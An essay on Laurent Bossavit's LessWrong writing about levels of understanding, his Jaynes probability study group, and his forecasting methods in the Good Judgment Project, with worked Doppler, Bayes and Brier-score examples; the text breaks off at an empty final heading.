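# Laurent Bossavit (Morendil) on LessWrong, 2010–2012: levels of understanding, group study, calibration and checking claims

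## Bossavit on LessWrong and the four levels of understanding

Laurent Bossavit is a French software developer and consultant who wrote on the internet forum LessWrong under the name Morendil. Most of his posts there between 2010 and 2012 are about the practical problem of how people can find out whether they really know what they think they know. He ran a study group on a difficult probability textbook, tried to put honest probabilities on forecasts, and looked for the evidence behind claims that software engineers repeat to one another. Some of his vocabulary came from a four-level scale of understanding that appeared on the forum in March 2010.

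LessWrong was then about a year old. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and human reasoning, and Robin Hanson had been the two main contributors to the group blog Overcoming Bias since November 2006. In March 2009, according to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality" and arranged them in thematic series, the "sequences". Members vote posts and comments up or down, and the net score, in points, roughly shows how the regulars received them. Newcomers could find the site difficult. A student who borrowed some of its ideas in *Understanding Your Understanding* (2014) called it "a bunch of CS majors trying to rewrite and rethink philosophy", but considered the group useful.

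### Who Morendil was

Bossavit came to LessWrong from software development. According to his biography on Leanpub, a self-publishing site, he worked as a programmer for twenty years and as an independent consultant for a few more, then ran Institut Agile. Agile methods have teams build software in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. He sat on the board of the Agile Alliance, received the 2006 Gordon Pask award for contributions to Agile practice, and co-founded the Coding Dojos, where programmers meet to practise together. Institut Agile collected empirical evidence on the limits as well as the benefits of Agile practices, according to InfoQ's *Laurent Bossavit on Creating an Archive of Agile Knowledge*. He later took a job with the French government, where, as he told Josiah Renaudin in *Better Thinking for Better Software*, his tasks included dealing with the administration's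 "technical debt", the extra work caused by old and hastily built systems.

Several pieces of evidence together make a good case that Bossavit is LessWrong's Morendil. His account on the code-sharing site GitHub and the author page for his book both show the handle Morendil next to his full name, so he does use the name. The link to the forum is inferred from similarities between the two. LessWrong's Morendil lived in Paris, spoke French as his first language and wrote about doubtful statistics in software engineering, which is also the subject of Bossavit's GitHub notes. The show notes of a podcast with Bossavit, Top End Devs' *226 RR The Leprechauns of Software Engineering with Laurent Bossavit*, list cognitive biases, calibration and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, all of which also interested the forum's Morendil.

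In the comments under *Less Wrong Book Club and Study Group*, the post that announced his study group, Bossavit described teaching himself English at about eleven. His father's science-fiction collection was sorted by author, so he started with an Asimov novel, a dictionary and a French translation. The first book was a struggle, but the next was easier, and after a while he could mostly do without the dictionary. He thought he became really fluent only later, once he had practised writing. Many years afterwards he tried the same method on German, and it didn't really work.

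Morendil's profile shows 9,461 points of "karma", the forum's running total of votes. His twenty most recent posts date from March 2011 to October 2017, and most of the substantial ones are from 2012. The best-received post, with 62 points and 150 comments, was about a chart that software engineers like to cite. Others covered the placebo effect, causal diagrams and forecasting, and one helped members set up a copy of the site's code to work on.

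AI hardly figures in that list, which is a little surprising on a forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In May 2011 Bossavit posted a link about Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which got 5 points and three comments. In 2017 he linked to *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game about a paperclip-making AI, and nobody commented. Only *John Baez interviews Eliezer*, a March 2011 link to an interview with Yudkowsky, started an argument, which turned to whether anyone could trust the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, to build a powerful AI safely. One member challenged the doubters to propose a way of checking "the trustworthiness of nine people in a basement".

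### From labels to regeneration

The forum post "Understanding your understanding", dated 22 March 2010, has 104 points and appears to be by another member, SilasBarta. Bossavit was using its terms within a few months. His study group was for people whose grasp of probability was "between levels 0 and 1", a phrase he credited to "a previous post".

The scale draws on an older test from Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part Of You*, which is to ask of each belief whether you could regenerate it if it were deleted from your mind. The test is meant to address a problem that the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about in AI programs. These programs stored facts as links between suggestively named symbols, such as one connecting HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer replaces the English names with arbitrary codes like G1073, the apparent knowledge vanishes, because it was only in the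 names. People can have the same problem. Someone who believes that light is waves because a physicist told them so might not notice any difference if the physicist had said "little curvy things" instead.

The scale turns this single question into four grades.

- **Level 0.** The person knows the words and how they go together, but the words don't connect to anything outside themselves. They yield no predictions.
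- **Level 1.** The person has a model that gives right answers, but it stands alone. The student blogger's example is high-school physics: the formulas work, the pupil can use them, and the pupil has no idea why they work or quite when to use which.
- **Level 2.** The model joins up with the rest of what the person knows, so they can see where it applies and what else would have to change if it were wrong.
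- **Level 3.** The connections are good enough that the person could rebuild a lost piece from what remained.

The student estimated that classmates were at level 3 in addition, level 1 in chemistry and probably level 0 in quantum mechanics. A level therefore describes how well a person understands one subject, and the same person can be at all four levels at once in different subjects.

The Doppler effect, the change in a siren's pitch as an ambulance goes by, can illustrate the whole scale. At level 0, a person hears the pitch drop and says "Doppler effect", perhaps adding that it has to do with waves. They can't say what they would hear if they drove past a parked ambulance with its siren on.

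At level 1 they have a formula. If a siren of frequency $f$ moves at speed $v$ straight towards a listener who is standing still, and sound travels at speed $c$, the listener hears

$$f' = f \cdot \frac{c}{c - v}$$

and once the siren is moving away, the minus sign becomes a plus. Take a 700 Hz siren, an ambulance doing 30 metres per second and sound at 343 metres per second. The formula gives about 767 Hz on the way in and 644 Hz on the way out, a drop of roughly three semitones. Those are good predictions, and a person could make them all day without knowing why $c - v$ is under the line. The trouble comes with the parked ambulance. If the listener drives towards it at the same 30 metres per second, the memorised formula gives 767 Hz again, but the right answer is 761. A moving listener needs a different formula, and nothing in the first one warns of that.

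At level 2 the person knows why the pitch changes. The siren sends out crests of pressure at regular intervals, and a moving ambulance travels toward the crests in front of it and away from those behind, so they bunch up in front and spread out behind. In the parked case, the crests keep their ordinary spacing and the driver runs into them more often. The person can also connect the siren to the ripples around a swimming duck and, with a correction from relativity, to the way astronomers work out a galaxy's motion from the colour of its light. They can also see that on a straight approach at a steady speed the pitch stays at 767 Hz and only the loudness rises, although many people expect the pitch to rise as the ambulance gets nearer.

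At level 3, a person who forgets the formula can derive it. Crests leave the siren $1/f$ seconds apart. In that time the earlier crest travels $c/f$ and the ambulance moves $v/f$ in the same direction, so the gap between crests is $(c - v)/f$. The crests reach the listener at speed $c$, and dividing $c$ by the gap gives the number that arrive each second, which is the formula.

### Where the ladder wobbles

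The siren also shows a weak point in the scale. Plenty of people could explain the bunched-up crests to a child but couldn't write down any equation. They have the connections that define level 2 but can't produce the numbers that someone at level 1 produces easily. This looks like a different kind of understanding rather than a higher or lower level. In another discussion on the forum, a member suggested labels of this kind: intuitive, analytical and teachable. A defender of the scale could reply that people who can explain the crests do make predictions, though only coarse ones (the pitch is higher when the siren is coming and lower when it is going). I think this defence works up to a point, but accepting it means accepting that precision and connectedness can vary separately, and a single number can't record both.

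Skill raises a similar difficulty. After publishing the scale, its author asked the forum's experts whether they had reached level 2 in their own subjects, and offered a test: given enough time, and using only what you know now or can work out from it, could you teach the subject one-on-one to a reasonably intelligent layperson, including every intermediate step? The author had lately tried something like it on their mother, a professional engineer, with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In the form they preferred, it reads

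$$O(H \mid E) = O(H) \cdot \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

In words, your new odds on a hypothesis $H$ are your old odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence $E$ is if $H$ is true than if it is false. She went through the theorem, a worked case about a car alarm and several extensions in an hour and a half to two hours, and kept asking for the next lesson.

Not every subject was so easy to explain. One member had trained about twenty people to draw vector maps, and none of them reached the trainer's speed and accuracy, because the trainer couldn't pass on the feel for approximating a curve. The trainees had a motive to work fast, since they could go home on full pay when they finished. Another member doubted that anyone could learn calligraphy from explanation without a lot of practice. The scale's author did not deny that in work like this a practised person with no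 theory may well outperform a theorist. The author called such people "level 1 savants", who do something very well but without deep understanding, and compared them to a cat, which survives long falls without knowing why its method works.

One member, thinking of academics, found that too dismissive. Universities are full of people who are brilliant in their field and dreadful at teaching it, the member said, and it seemed wrong to call their understanding trivial. The member also asked why understanding mathematics should require understanding other people. The author asked in reply why, if their understanding is so deep, they can't find another way to explain something when a student doesn't follow the first, since a well-connected model offers many. But the author conceded that one could imagine a "level 3 savant", who could trace an odd result to a faulty assumption outside their own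 specialty and still couldn't say how they had done it. The author thought such a person was possible but very unlikely.

I think the objector has the stronger argument. A biologist in the same discussion, who had taught for years, said there was a knack to finding the right starting point and analogy for a particular student, and that someone who understood a subject less well might teach it better. If so, a failed lesson is weak evidence about what the teacher knows, though a successful one is stronger evidence, at least if the student started from nothing and asked awkward questions.

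Nobody could regenerate everything, so "level 3" means little unless one specifies how much knowledge is lost and what remains to rebuild it from. Yudkowsky's essay already treats the test as a matter of depth. He thinks he could re-prove Pythagoras' theorem if he lost all the proofs. If he lost the theorem too, he is less sure he would notice there was something to prove, though he expects he could work out the long side of a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4. He leaves open whether he would reinvent mathematical proof if he lost the idea of it.

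The comments under the essay add two complications. First, one reader, who learned as little as possible by rote and derived the rest when needed, pointed out that knowledge stored this compactly can't survive random losses because there is nothing spare to rebuild from. Another commenter explained the trade-off with a symmetric table of numbers. One can memorise every entry, or notice the symmetry and memorise half, which shows more understanding but leaves less backup. Second, a parent who had forgotten school algebra was helping a daughter with an equation and unexpectedly arrived at the quadratic formula. The parent found this satisfying but couldn't tell how much faint memory had guided the work. Nobody can really delete a belief to run the test, so an honest person may pass it by half remembering.

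Writing a program tests one's understanding with less reliance on self-assessment, because a computer does not fill in missing steps as a polite listener might. A LessWrong post about learning to program, whose argument one commenter restated as Morendil's, defends this use of programming. It describes every bug as a mismatch between what the programmer believes and what is true, and programming as a way to understand a subject better by writing it out in a formal notation.

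Members objected that many bugs are only typing errors and reveal nothing about the programmer's grasp of the problem. One of them, who graded mathematical proofs, cared a good deal whether a student had made a false step or a slip of arithmetic. The objection seems right, and correct output doesn't show understanding either. As Yudkowsky's essay observes, a program that merely plays back "seven plus six is thirteen" gives the correct answer without doing any arithmetic. Still, programming can expose gaps in understanding that conversation hides. One participant, who had been trying to make a small program that fills in text templates handle indentation correctly, found indentation much harder to define than to recognise.

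## The study group on Jaynes's probability textbook

Other people can also expose gaps in understanding, and in June 2010 Bossavit began looking for people to study with. He wanted to study *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes left unfinished at his death and Larry Bretthorst edited for publication. Jaynes takes the Bayesian view that a probability is a degree of belief, which evidence should change by fixed rules.

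In an earlier comment in an open thread on the forum, someone, apparently Bossavit, had asked who would like to work through the book together. One person said yes. The commenter had expected many more, and wondered whether open threads were a poor place to ask or whether everyone else found Jaynes elementary. The first explanation looks more likely in hindsight. On 9 June Bossavit posted *Less Wrong Book Club and Study Group*, addressed to people "between levels 0 and 1" in Bayesian probability. Less than a week later, Morendil (2010), in *Book Club Update and Chapter 1*, counted 57 people from at least 11 countries who meant to take part.

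### The plan and the people who signed up

The members were to be peers, and the facilitator did not need to be a teacher or an expert. Every week or two the facilitator would post a summary of one section of the book, with a few questions or an exercise to start the discussion. Members would post solutions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that nobody read an answer by accident. Bossavit asked each person for a few hours a week. He also collected members' locations so that those who lived near each other could meet, and scheduled online chats for the rest. In a draft of *Less Wrong Book Club and Study Group* he had asked for a second facilitator, because "backup would be nice".

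Bossavit had read partway through chapter 6 and thought rusty school mathematics would be enough to get that far. One volunteer had a mathematics degree and twenty years' experience of teaching technical subjects, while another remembered no mathematics beyond junior high school. Several had already tried the book alone. One of them reached chapter 7 before realising that they had understood about 30% of it, and another was about 70% of the way through before noticing that they lacked the mathematics to appreciate it fully. Both had read hundreds of pages before recognising the problem, which is a good argument for some kind of outside check.

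The proposal promised "deliberate practice", a term from psychology for practice aimed at particular weaknesses, with feedback on each attempt. The experienced teacher advised everyone to count only the hours spent on exercises. The teacher said that reading gives no feedback, so readers don't know whether they have learned anything, though they think they do. Bossavit replied that discussion could partly make up for this, since someone else's question may correct a misconception or draw attention to a point that had seemed trivial. This is true only of members who answer the questions, because reading the thread without replying gives no more feedback than reading the book.

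### Clouds, rain and a robot

Chapter 1 presents probability as an extension of logic. Ordinary deduction needs certainty. If A implies B and A is true, then B is true, and if B is false, so is A. But people also reason in a weaker way. If A implies B and B turns out to be true, they consider A more plausible. Jaynes wants rules for this weaker kind of inference that are as definite as the rules of deduction.

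His example of rain and clouds also separates logical connection from physical cause. Rain at 10:30 implies clouds at 10:15. The physical cause runs the other way, since the clouds produce the rain and an event at 10:30 can't affect the sky a quarter of an hour earlier. "Implies" here means only that someone who knew about the rain could infer the clouds. The reverse inference, from clouds to rain, is the weaker kind, and the product rule that Jaynes derives in chapter 2 shows how strong it is. With $A$ for the rain, $B$ for the clouds and $C$ for everything known beforehand,

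$$P(A \mid BC) = P(A \mid C) \cdot \frac{P(B \mid AC)}{P(B \mid C)}$$

Rain guarantees clouds, so $P(B \mid AC)$ is 1. If the chance of rain is 20% and the chance of clouds is 50%, seeing clouds raises the chance of rain to 40%.

A member called taiyo noticed that for some true implications, learning that the second part is true doesn't make the first part more likely. "If the garbage can is green then frogs are amphibians" is true in formal logic because frogs are amphibians, but learning about frogs doesn't help anyone work out the colour of the can. The formula gives the same result. Anyone who already knows that frogs are amphibians has $P(B \mid C) = 1$, so the fraction is 1 and the probability of $A$ doesn't change.

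Jaynes imagines building a robot that reasons by stated rules, so that he can avoid arguments about how human brains work. The robot represents the plausibility of every proposition as a real number, and new evidence must change these numbers in the direction that agrees with common sense. The robot must also be consistent, which means using all the relevant information it has and giving equal numbers to equivalent states of knowledge. In the next chapter, Jaynes argues that these requirements are enough to determine the ordinary rules of probability.

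One member, kmccarty, doubted that a single number could hold everything the robot ought to know. A person may assign a probability of one half to heads on an ordinary coin, based on plenty of experience, and also to drawing a white ball from an urn they know almost nothing about. Morendil answered that the difference lies in the spread of belief over possible biases, which for the coin is a sharp spike at one half. A calculation supports him by showing that the two beliefs respond very differently to evidence. Suppose the urn holds only black and white balls, every proportion of white seems equally likely, and each ball goes back after a draw. Ten whites in a row then raise the probability of another white from one half to 11/12, while ten heads in a row from an ordinary coin should hardly change the probability of heads on the next toss.

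Under the same post, Christian Szegedy raised the harder problem that nobody could build the robot. A few dozen independent statements, each uncertain, can be joined into a long formula with "and", "or" and "not". The formula's probability must be above zero if at least one combination of true and false statements makes it true, and exactly zero otherwise. A perfectly consistent robot would therefore have to tell the two cases apart every time. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly in all cases. Checking every combination of 60 statements would take about $10^{18}$ steps. Szegedy added that a robot required to use all its information might even have to work out whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general.

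The member xamdam replied that exact calculation is also intractable in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Approximate methods can handle networks of a good size, xamdam added, and are still Bayesian. Szegedy agreed, and had never meant that an AI built on Bayesian principles was impossible or a bad idea. Bossavit then quoted Jaynes's remark that the robot is "quite literally real", because computers already do nearly all serious probability calculations. Szegedy took this to mean that a program exists for each separate operation. Programs also exist for each rule of logical deduction, and together they could eventually print every provable theorem, but they would take far too long to be useful as a mathematician.

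Szegedy seems to be right about the robot, but this does little to weaken the chapter, because an approximation needs something to approximate and Jaynes's rules supply it. The rules offer little help, though, in choosing which inconsistencies to accept when time is short, and any real reasoner has to make that choice.

### Whether to read a book that is too hard

The sharpest disagreement was about whether the group should exist. One member, commenting on *Less Wrong Book Club and Study Group*, argued that following a technical text, or even acing the exam on it, isn't enough. Without the fluency that comes from long work on more basic material, the member said, what one learns stays superficial and soon fades. The member compared studying without that fluency to reading a novel in a barely known language with a dictionary, where one can translate every sentence and still miss the subtle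 points. The member advised those who find Jaynes easy to read him alone and those who need help to find something simpler, which left no one for a study group to serve.

Bossavit, who had learned English this way, still thought a difficult and rewarding work could be a good way into a new subject. He admitted that his own background had gaps, such as a shaky grasp of binomial coefficients. He could therefore follow some of Jaynes's derivations but not reproduce them, and he hoped the group would help. The critic had held the same view of difficult books for years, and "it cost me dearly". Advanced books don't mention the elementary tools they rest on, so readers can go a long way without discovering that they lack them.

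The language comparison probably favours the critic more than Bossavit allowed. A child reading a novel with a dictionary gets practice because common words recur thousands of times, whereas a textbook may use a trick of algebra only once. Following a derivation without being able to reproduce it is also close to what the critic was warning about. But the critic's two kinds of reader leave out a third, who gets through most of a chapter and gets stuck in three or four places. Someone who knows binomial coefficients can help that reader faster than a whole elementary course would. Another member, who had joined to revisit the basics, recommended going back and forth between them and hard material.

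Some defenders of the group didn't need help with the text. One liked to study alone first and then compare conclusions, and found that explaining things to others often revealed small gaps they had "papered over". Another found the early chapters easy but wanted company for motivation, because they never finished technical books without a reason to.

Another member predicted that the group would fail, based on earlier online reading groups. Those had failed with *Dune* once, *The Book of the New Sun* twice, and two programming books, *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* and *Real World Haskell*, several times each. The member blamed unclear objectives and clumsy technical arrangements, and suggested many short exercises that a computer could mark.

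Bossavit asked what would count as failure. If success meant getting most people to the end of the book, he expected to fail too and wouldn't be much bothered. He cared about relative success, meaning whether he and the others got more out of Jaynes than they would have alone. He had learned a lot about programming from an online group on *Structure and Interpretation*, a book on the sceptic's list. Relative success is a sensible goal, since someone who learns two chapters well and then leaves has still gained. But it is very hard to check, because nobody knows what the members would have learned alone, and Bossavit proposed no way of estimating it. The sceptic usefully added that founders can spend so much effort on running a group that they learn less than they would have without it.

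### Three chapters

Few people attended the live meetings from the start. By the week of 21 June, 80 people had signed up on the spreadsheet, but only 16 had given a preferred time. A member called magfrump went to the chat channel at the time listed for San Francisco, stayed for about an hour and found nobody discussing the book.

Bossavit moved the group on with *Book Club Update, Chapter 2 of Probability Theory* on 29 June. He said he couldn't follow all the mathematics in the chapter, which derives the rules of probability from the demands on the robot and needs some calculus. Members explained the derivatives to one another and argued over a missing step in a proof. Later in the thread, someone asked why there was so little discussion of the second half of the chapter, and whether participation was falling.

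The spreadsheet had more than 90 names by the 16 July post *Book Club Update, Chapter 3 of Probability Theory*. Bossavit was going on holiday until the end of the month and asked for someone to take over as facilitator, but nobody did. One member eventually wrote "Uh. Hello? Is anybody out there?", suggested the next reading, and guessed that half a dozen people remained. When only two or three answered, someone proposed that they give up the group and carry on separately. It was evidently Bossavit who replied, still on holiday, promising to return to the topic in some form and mentioning a plan to ask the original participants what had happened to them.

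Chapter 3 is the last chapter the group is known to have started, and Bossavit is its only known facilitator. His absence probably ended the group, and the backup he had wanted in June might have kept it going a little longer. But most people had gone quiet before he left. The forum member gwern later said of such readings that people "lack the Conscientiousness to finish them", which fits the numbers but doesn't explain why other groups have got further. The University of Cambridge's *Machine Learning Book Reading Club*, for example, announced a discussion of chapters 8 and 9 of Jaynes.

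The three updates received 20, 10 and 6 points. The falling scores don't show that the course was failing, because anyone who read the forum could vote, and most of those readers had never joined the group. The third post was also largely a holiday notice with a reading assignment. The number of names on the spreadsheet rose while the votes fell, but it doesn't measure learning either, because signing up took a minute and many people never took their names off.

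The threads contain better evidence, but only about the few people who posted. An exercise in chapter 2 involves finding the minimum probability that two propositions are both true, given the probability of each. If one has probability 70% and the other 60%, the chance of both is at least 30%, because otherwise the chance of at least one would exceed 100%. One member spent half an hour on this part without solving it. Another took far longer than expected and only afterwards saw how simple the answer was. More than a year later, a reader working through the book posted a full solution for later readers.

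One exchange about chapter 3 concerned a symmetry in drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, four of them good, and someone draws three. The probability that exactly two of the three are good is 30%. With three good balls and four draws, the probability of exactly two good ones is also 30%. A member knew that this kind of symmetry could be proved from the formulas but couldn't see why it held, and had also misremembered which two numbers to swap. Others corrected the mistake and pointed out that every ball carries two labels, good or bad and drawn or left. The member then put the explanation in their own words. If you mark some balls "good" at random, put them all back, mark some "drawn" at random, and count the balls with both marks, it can't matter which marking comes first. Reading alone, the member would probably have kept the misremembered version for a long time.

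A smaller group got a similar benefit with much less organisation. In *Reading Jaynes*, De Young (2012) told a LessWrong group in Waterloo about meeting another member in April 2012 to discuss chapter 1. They found the chapter straightforward and had little to say about it, but the other member cleared up the meaning of "A implies B", which De Young had found the least intuitive idea in it. They had no guide, goals or notes, and lost time arguing about what the text said because neither had brought the book.

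Bossavit may have gained less than he hoped. He had read as far as chapter 6 before the group began, and it stopped in chapter 3, so it covered only pages he had already seen. He did get help with mathematics he had skipped, but he spent several weeks on summaries and scheduling. He remained interested in probability for professional reasons, and was planning a series of articles on using Bayesian thinking to estimate how long software projects will take.

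## Calibration and the six forecasting tools

An estimate of how long a software project will take is a forecast, and by 2010 Bossavit was trying to improve the calibration of his own forecasts for work. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. When a well-calibrated person calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. As Bossavit pointed out, anyone can get perfect calibration by tossing a coin a thousand times and predicting 50% every time. Someone who consults climate averages and someone who looks out of the window may both be well calibrated about today's temperature, but the second person's forecasts are more useful.

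He had met the idea in an essay by Yudkowsky. He first publicly put numbers on his beliefs about the case of Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court convicted of murder in 2009 and a higher court later cleared. He called the exercise "an eye-opener", because it showed him that everyday opinions correspond to degrees of certainty, and that this has consequences. The next year he was practising on PredictionBook, a website where people record predictions with probabilities and later mark whether they came true.

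Then he saw an announcement on LessWrong for the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's entry in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Tetlock is a psychologist known for studying how badly experts predict politics. He had promised those experts anonymity, and there were no public winners or losers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes the IARPA contest, by contrast, as a true tournament, concerned with how well people can forecast at their best. According to the recruiting post, *Test your forecasting ability*, five teams would compete from mid-2011. The post offered volunteers a chance to learn their forecasting "batting average".

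Bossavit applied and was surprised to get in. In the first season, from summer 2011 to spring 2012, he came fifth on his team, which placed modestly.

### Poker and the waterline

In October 2012, during the second season, he began a series of posts on what he had learned. The first, *Raising the waterline*, uses a model from *The Signal and the Noise* by Nate Silver, a statistician who forecasts elections. Silver had made a living from online poker for part of the 2000s, until he stopped making money from it. His graph plots accuracy against effort, and the curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Silver estimated that someone who learns to fold the worst hands, bet the best ones and think a little about what the opponent holds might make the same decision as a top player 80% of the time, with 20% of the study.

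The waterline is a horizontal line across the graph that marks how well the typical competitor plays. When it is low, players can make money by knowing just the basics. A 2006 US law drove many weak amateurs out of online poker, so the waterline rose and the remaining players had to work very hard for a small advantage.

Bossavit restated the rule to mean that 20% of the effort makes you better than 80% of the population, which is a different claim. A player who agrees with the best players on 80% of hands will still tend to lose if everyone else at the table agrees with the best players on 85%.

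He also drew a test from the model. If a few simple techniques reliably let you outperform your peers, that is some evidence of a low waterline. If they don't, you may be applying them badly, the basics may help less in that field, or the competition may be better than you thought. LessWrong's regulars believed that most people were bad at thinking in probabilities, so they ought to do well in a forecasting contest.

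Bossavit admitted that the curve lacked data. Silver had figures showing that good poker players make their money from mediocre ones, but no evidence that anyone had measured the relation between effort and gain. Readers had the same worry. A novelist mentioned the common belief that every writer has to get a million bad words out first, which takes a thousand hours at a thousand words an hour, and asked whether that was 20% of the effort or 80%. The test works without the exact curve, as long as the early gains are large and competitors haven't made them yet.

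Bossavit planned to end the series with *Raising the discussion waterline*, a "shamelessly speculative coda" on whether a few basic tactics could help internet discussions reach correct conclusions. He seems never to have posted it. On his Morendil profile, the next post after the forecasting posts is a link about Tetlock from December 2012, and no later post has that title.

### Making a first forecast

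A forecast needs a question that somebody can settle. "Google Earth will become a video gaming platform" has no deadline, so it can never turn out false. Bossavit liked how carefully the project and its sponsor made their questions possible to settle. When they asked whether a government force would gain control of the Somali town of Kismayo, they named the BBC, Reuters and the *Economist* as the sources for the answer and required that none of the reports be reversed within 48 hours.

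His advice in *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* starts with favouring the status quo, an idea he got from a blog post by Paul Hewitt, another participant. Many questions concerned possibilities that were prominent in the news, and people tend to overrate the likelihood of whatever comes easily to mind. One question was whether Marine Le Pen would cease to be a candidate for the French presidency before 10 April 2012. Few people who start a presidential campaign give up before the vote, so the starting probability should be low. Her party regularly complained of trouble collecting the endorsements that candidates need, which was some evidence for a change, but this had kept its candidate out only once, in 1981. Bossavit scored well on the question and credited his home advantage as a French citizen.

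A forecaster in the second season noticed the same pattern, reporting in IR Blog's *The Amateur Forecaster's Diary Pt. 2* that questions about violence and dictators generally ended in the status quo, with three surprises. But Bossavit told a reader who was predicting the state of China in 2035 that nearly everything changes over long enough periods.

The second tool is to consider the complement, the probability that the event does not happen. Several of Bossavit's team-mates gave a 75% chance that the UN refugee agency's count of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 2013. The count was growing by 1,000 to 2,000 a day, and tens of thousands more people were already waiting to register. It passed 250,000 in October 2012. Even a late forecast of 91%, Bossavit wrote, implied a nearly one in ten chance that the war would suddenly stop and everyone would go home. He guessed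 that people were translating "sure" into a fairly high number without asking what the remainder stood for, or that warnings about overconfidence had scared them away from extreme numbers.

This case also shows that the first tool, favouring the status quo, works only after the forecaster has decided what is likely to stay the same. A forecaster who assumed that the number of refugees would stay the same would have got the question badly wrong. Bossavit assumed that the war would continue and that the number would therefore keep growing.

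His third tool is the reference class, a set of similar past cases whose frequencies give a starting probability. In late September 2012 the project asked how the UN's food price index would change that month. Bossavit downloaded the past figures. A 3% change was about 6.4 points, and since August 2011 the index had risen by that much once and fallen by that much three times. It had changed little in about two thirds of the twelve months, including one in which it had not moved at all. He treated rises and falls as about equally likely, although three of the four big changes were falls. This was reasonable, since four tosses of a fair coin have a 50% chance of splitting three to one.

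Because a drought in the United States might lead to food shortages, he then moved ten percentage points of probability from the two kinds of fall to the two kinds of rise. He made no further changes. The index rose by less than 3%.

The project scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened, counted as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

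| Change in the index | First forecast | Squared gap | Final forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 3% or more | 15% | 0.0225 | 20% | 0.0400 |
| Up less than 3% (occurred) | 30% | 0.4900 | 35% | 0.4225 |
| Down less than 3% | 30% | 0.0900 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Down more than 3% | 15% | 0.0225 | 10% | 0.0100 |
| No change | 10% | 0.0100 | 10% | 0.0100 |
| **Total** | | **0.635** | | **0.545** |

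Only three of the nine forecasters did better. Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome 20% would have scored 0.80, so the past data improved his score by 0.165 and the drought correction by another 0.09. The correction was riskier, because it would have worsened his score from 0.635 to 0.745 if the index had fallen slightly instead. One month's result isn't enough to tell whether he was right to make it.

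One reader wanted forecasters to split questions into parts so that they could see which part they had got wrong. Bossavit replied that a rival team, DAGGRE, worked this way and that he might have liked to join it, but that he didn't find splitting useful himself. His example was a question about whether any of the three convicted members of the Russian band Pussy Riot would have her sentence reduced. One of them was freed because guards had thrown her out of the cathedral before she could take out her guitar. Bossavit hadn't known about the guitar, and thought that by making separate forecasts for each woman and each legal ground he would have been claiming knowledge he didn't have.

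He suspected that splitting a question into parts suited "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who apply one big idea everywhere, more than "foxes", who use many small ones. The reader thought the opposite, since each part can get its own method. Later evidence gives the reader some support. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* includes "Fermi-izing", or breaking a question into parts that are easier to estimate, among the practices associated with success, though low on the list.

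### Changing a forecast

*Raising the forecasting waterline (part 2)* followed on 12 October. A reader had asked when it would appear, and Bossavit gave a 45% chance to the next day, 25% to the weekend, 10% to Monday and 20% to later. The reader thought this was optimistic. Bossavit then stayed up until three in the morning to finish a draft, and the post came out on time. Forecasts about one's own actions are awkward because publishing them can change the result.

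Bossavit had no control over the outcomes of most of the project's questions, and for these the difficulty was how to respond to news. People may swing with every headline or read each one as support for what they already think. Bossavit's fourth tool is to write down in advance what would change your mind. On 18 September he gave a 90% chance that official talks between the Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas would begin before 2013. He added that he would revise "significantly" towards "No" if the meeting planned for 8 October was postponed. The parties announced a delay on 1 October, and he lowered his forecast to 75%.

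The talks opened in Norway later that month, so the revision made his forecast slightly less accurate. It was still reasonable, because a postponement is a bad sign for peace talks. His note was weak because it said "significantly", which would have allowed a cut of five points or of fifty. A specific number would have left him less room to excuse himself.

The fifth tool is to ignore your own past forecasts. He learned this from a forecast he was slow to revise. In July 2012 he gave 90% to the euro falling below $1.20 before the end of the year. European governments then acted to support the currency, and it stayed strong. He knew about the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of letting past losses affect present choices, but still lowered his forecast only to 80% and then 70% before admitting that he now expected the answer to be "No".

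What made this irrational is that the project computed a score for every day a question was open and then averaged them. Nothing he did in September could alter the loss from July, and for the remaining days the best forecast was simply what he now believed. The reason is that the Brier score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true probability. Suppose you believe that an event has probability $p$ and you announce $q$. For a yes/no question, your expected score is

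$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what you announce. The second is a penalty for the gap between your announcement and your belief, and is zero only when the two are equal. If Bossavit had come to believe the euro had a 20% chance of falling that far (an invented figure), staying at 90% would have given him an expected score of 0.65 for each remaining day, compared with 0.16 for saying 20%.

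Bossavit had written that steps of 5% are precise enough except near the extremes. A reader objected that the difference between 90% and 95% is usually larger than that between 50% and 55%, and told him to "think in logs." In odds, the first change is from 9:1 to 19:1, while the second is from 1:1 to about 1.2:1. Bossavit answered that this matters less under the Brier score. When someone else asked whether odds would help people avoid the Syrian error, he said that he had trouble with odds and rarely used them.

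He was right about the contest. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.000625 to the expected score anywhere on the scale. Outside a contest, the reader has the better case. Going from 90% to 95% halves the chance that the event won't happen, which matters to someone deciding whether to insure against that outcome.

Another participant pointed out that the worst possible score in the project was 2, not 1 as Bossavit had said. Bossavit's own description of the rule for several outcomes explains the difference. If "yes" and "no" count as two outcomes, the same error is counted twice, which doubles every score without changing who wins. Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, likewise notes that the tournament score is twice the squared error.

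### When exaggeration pays

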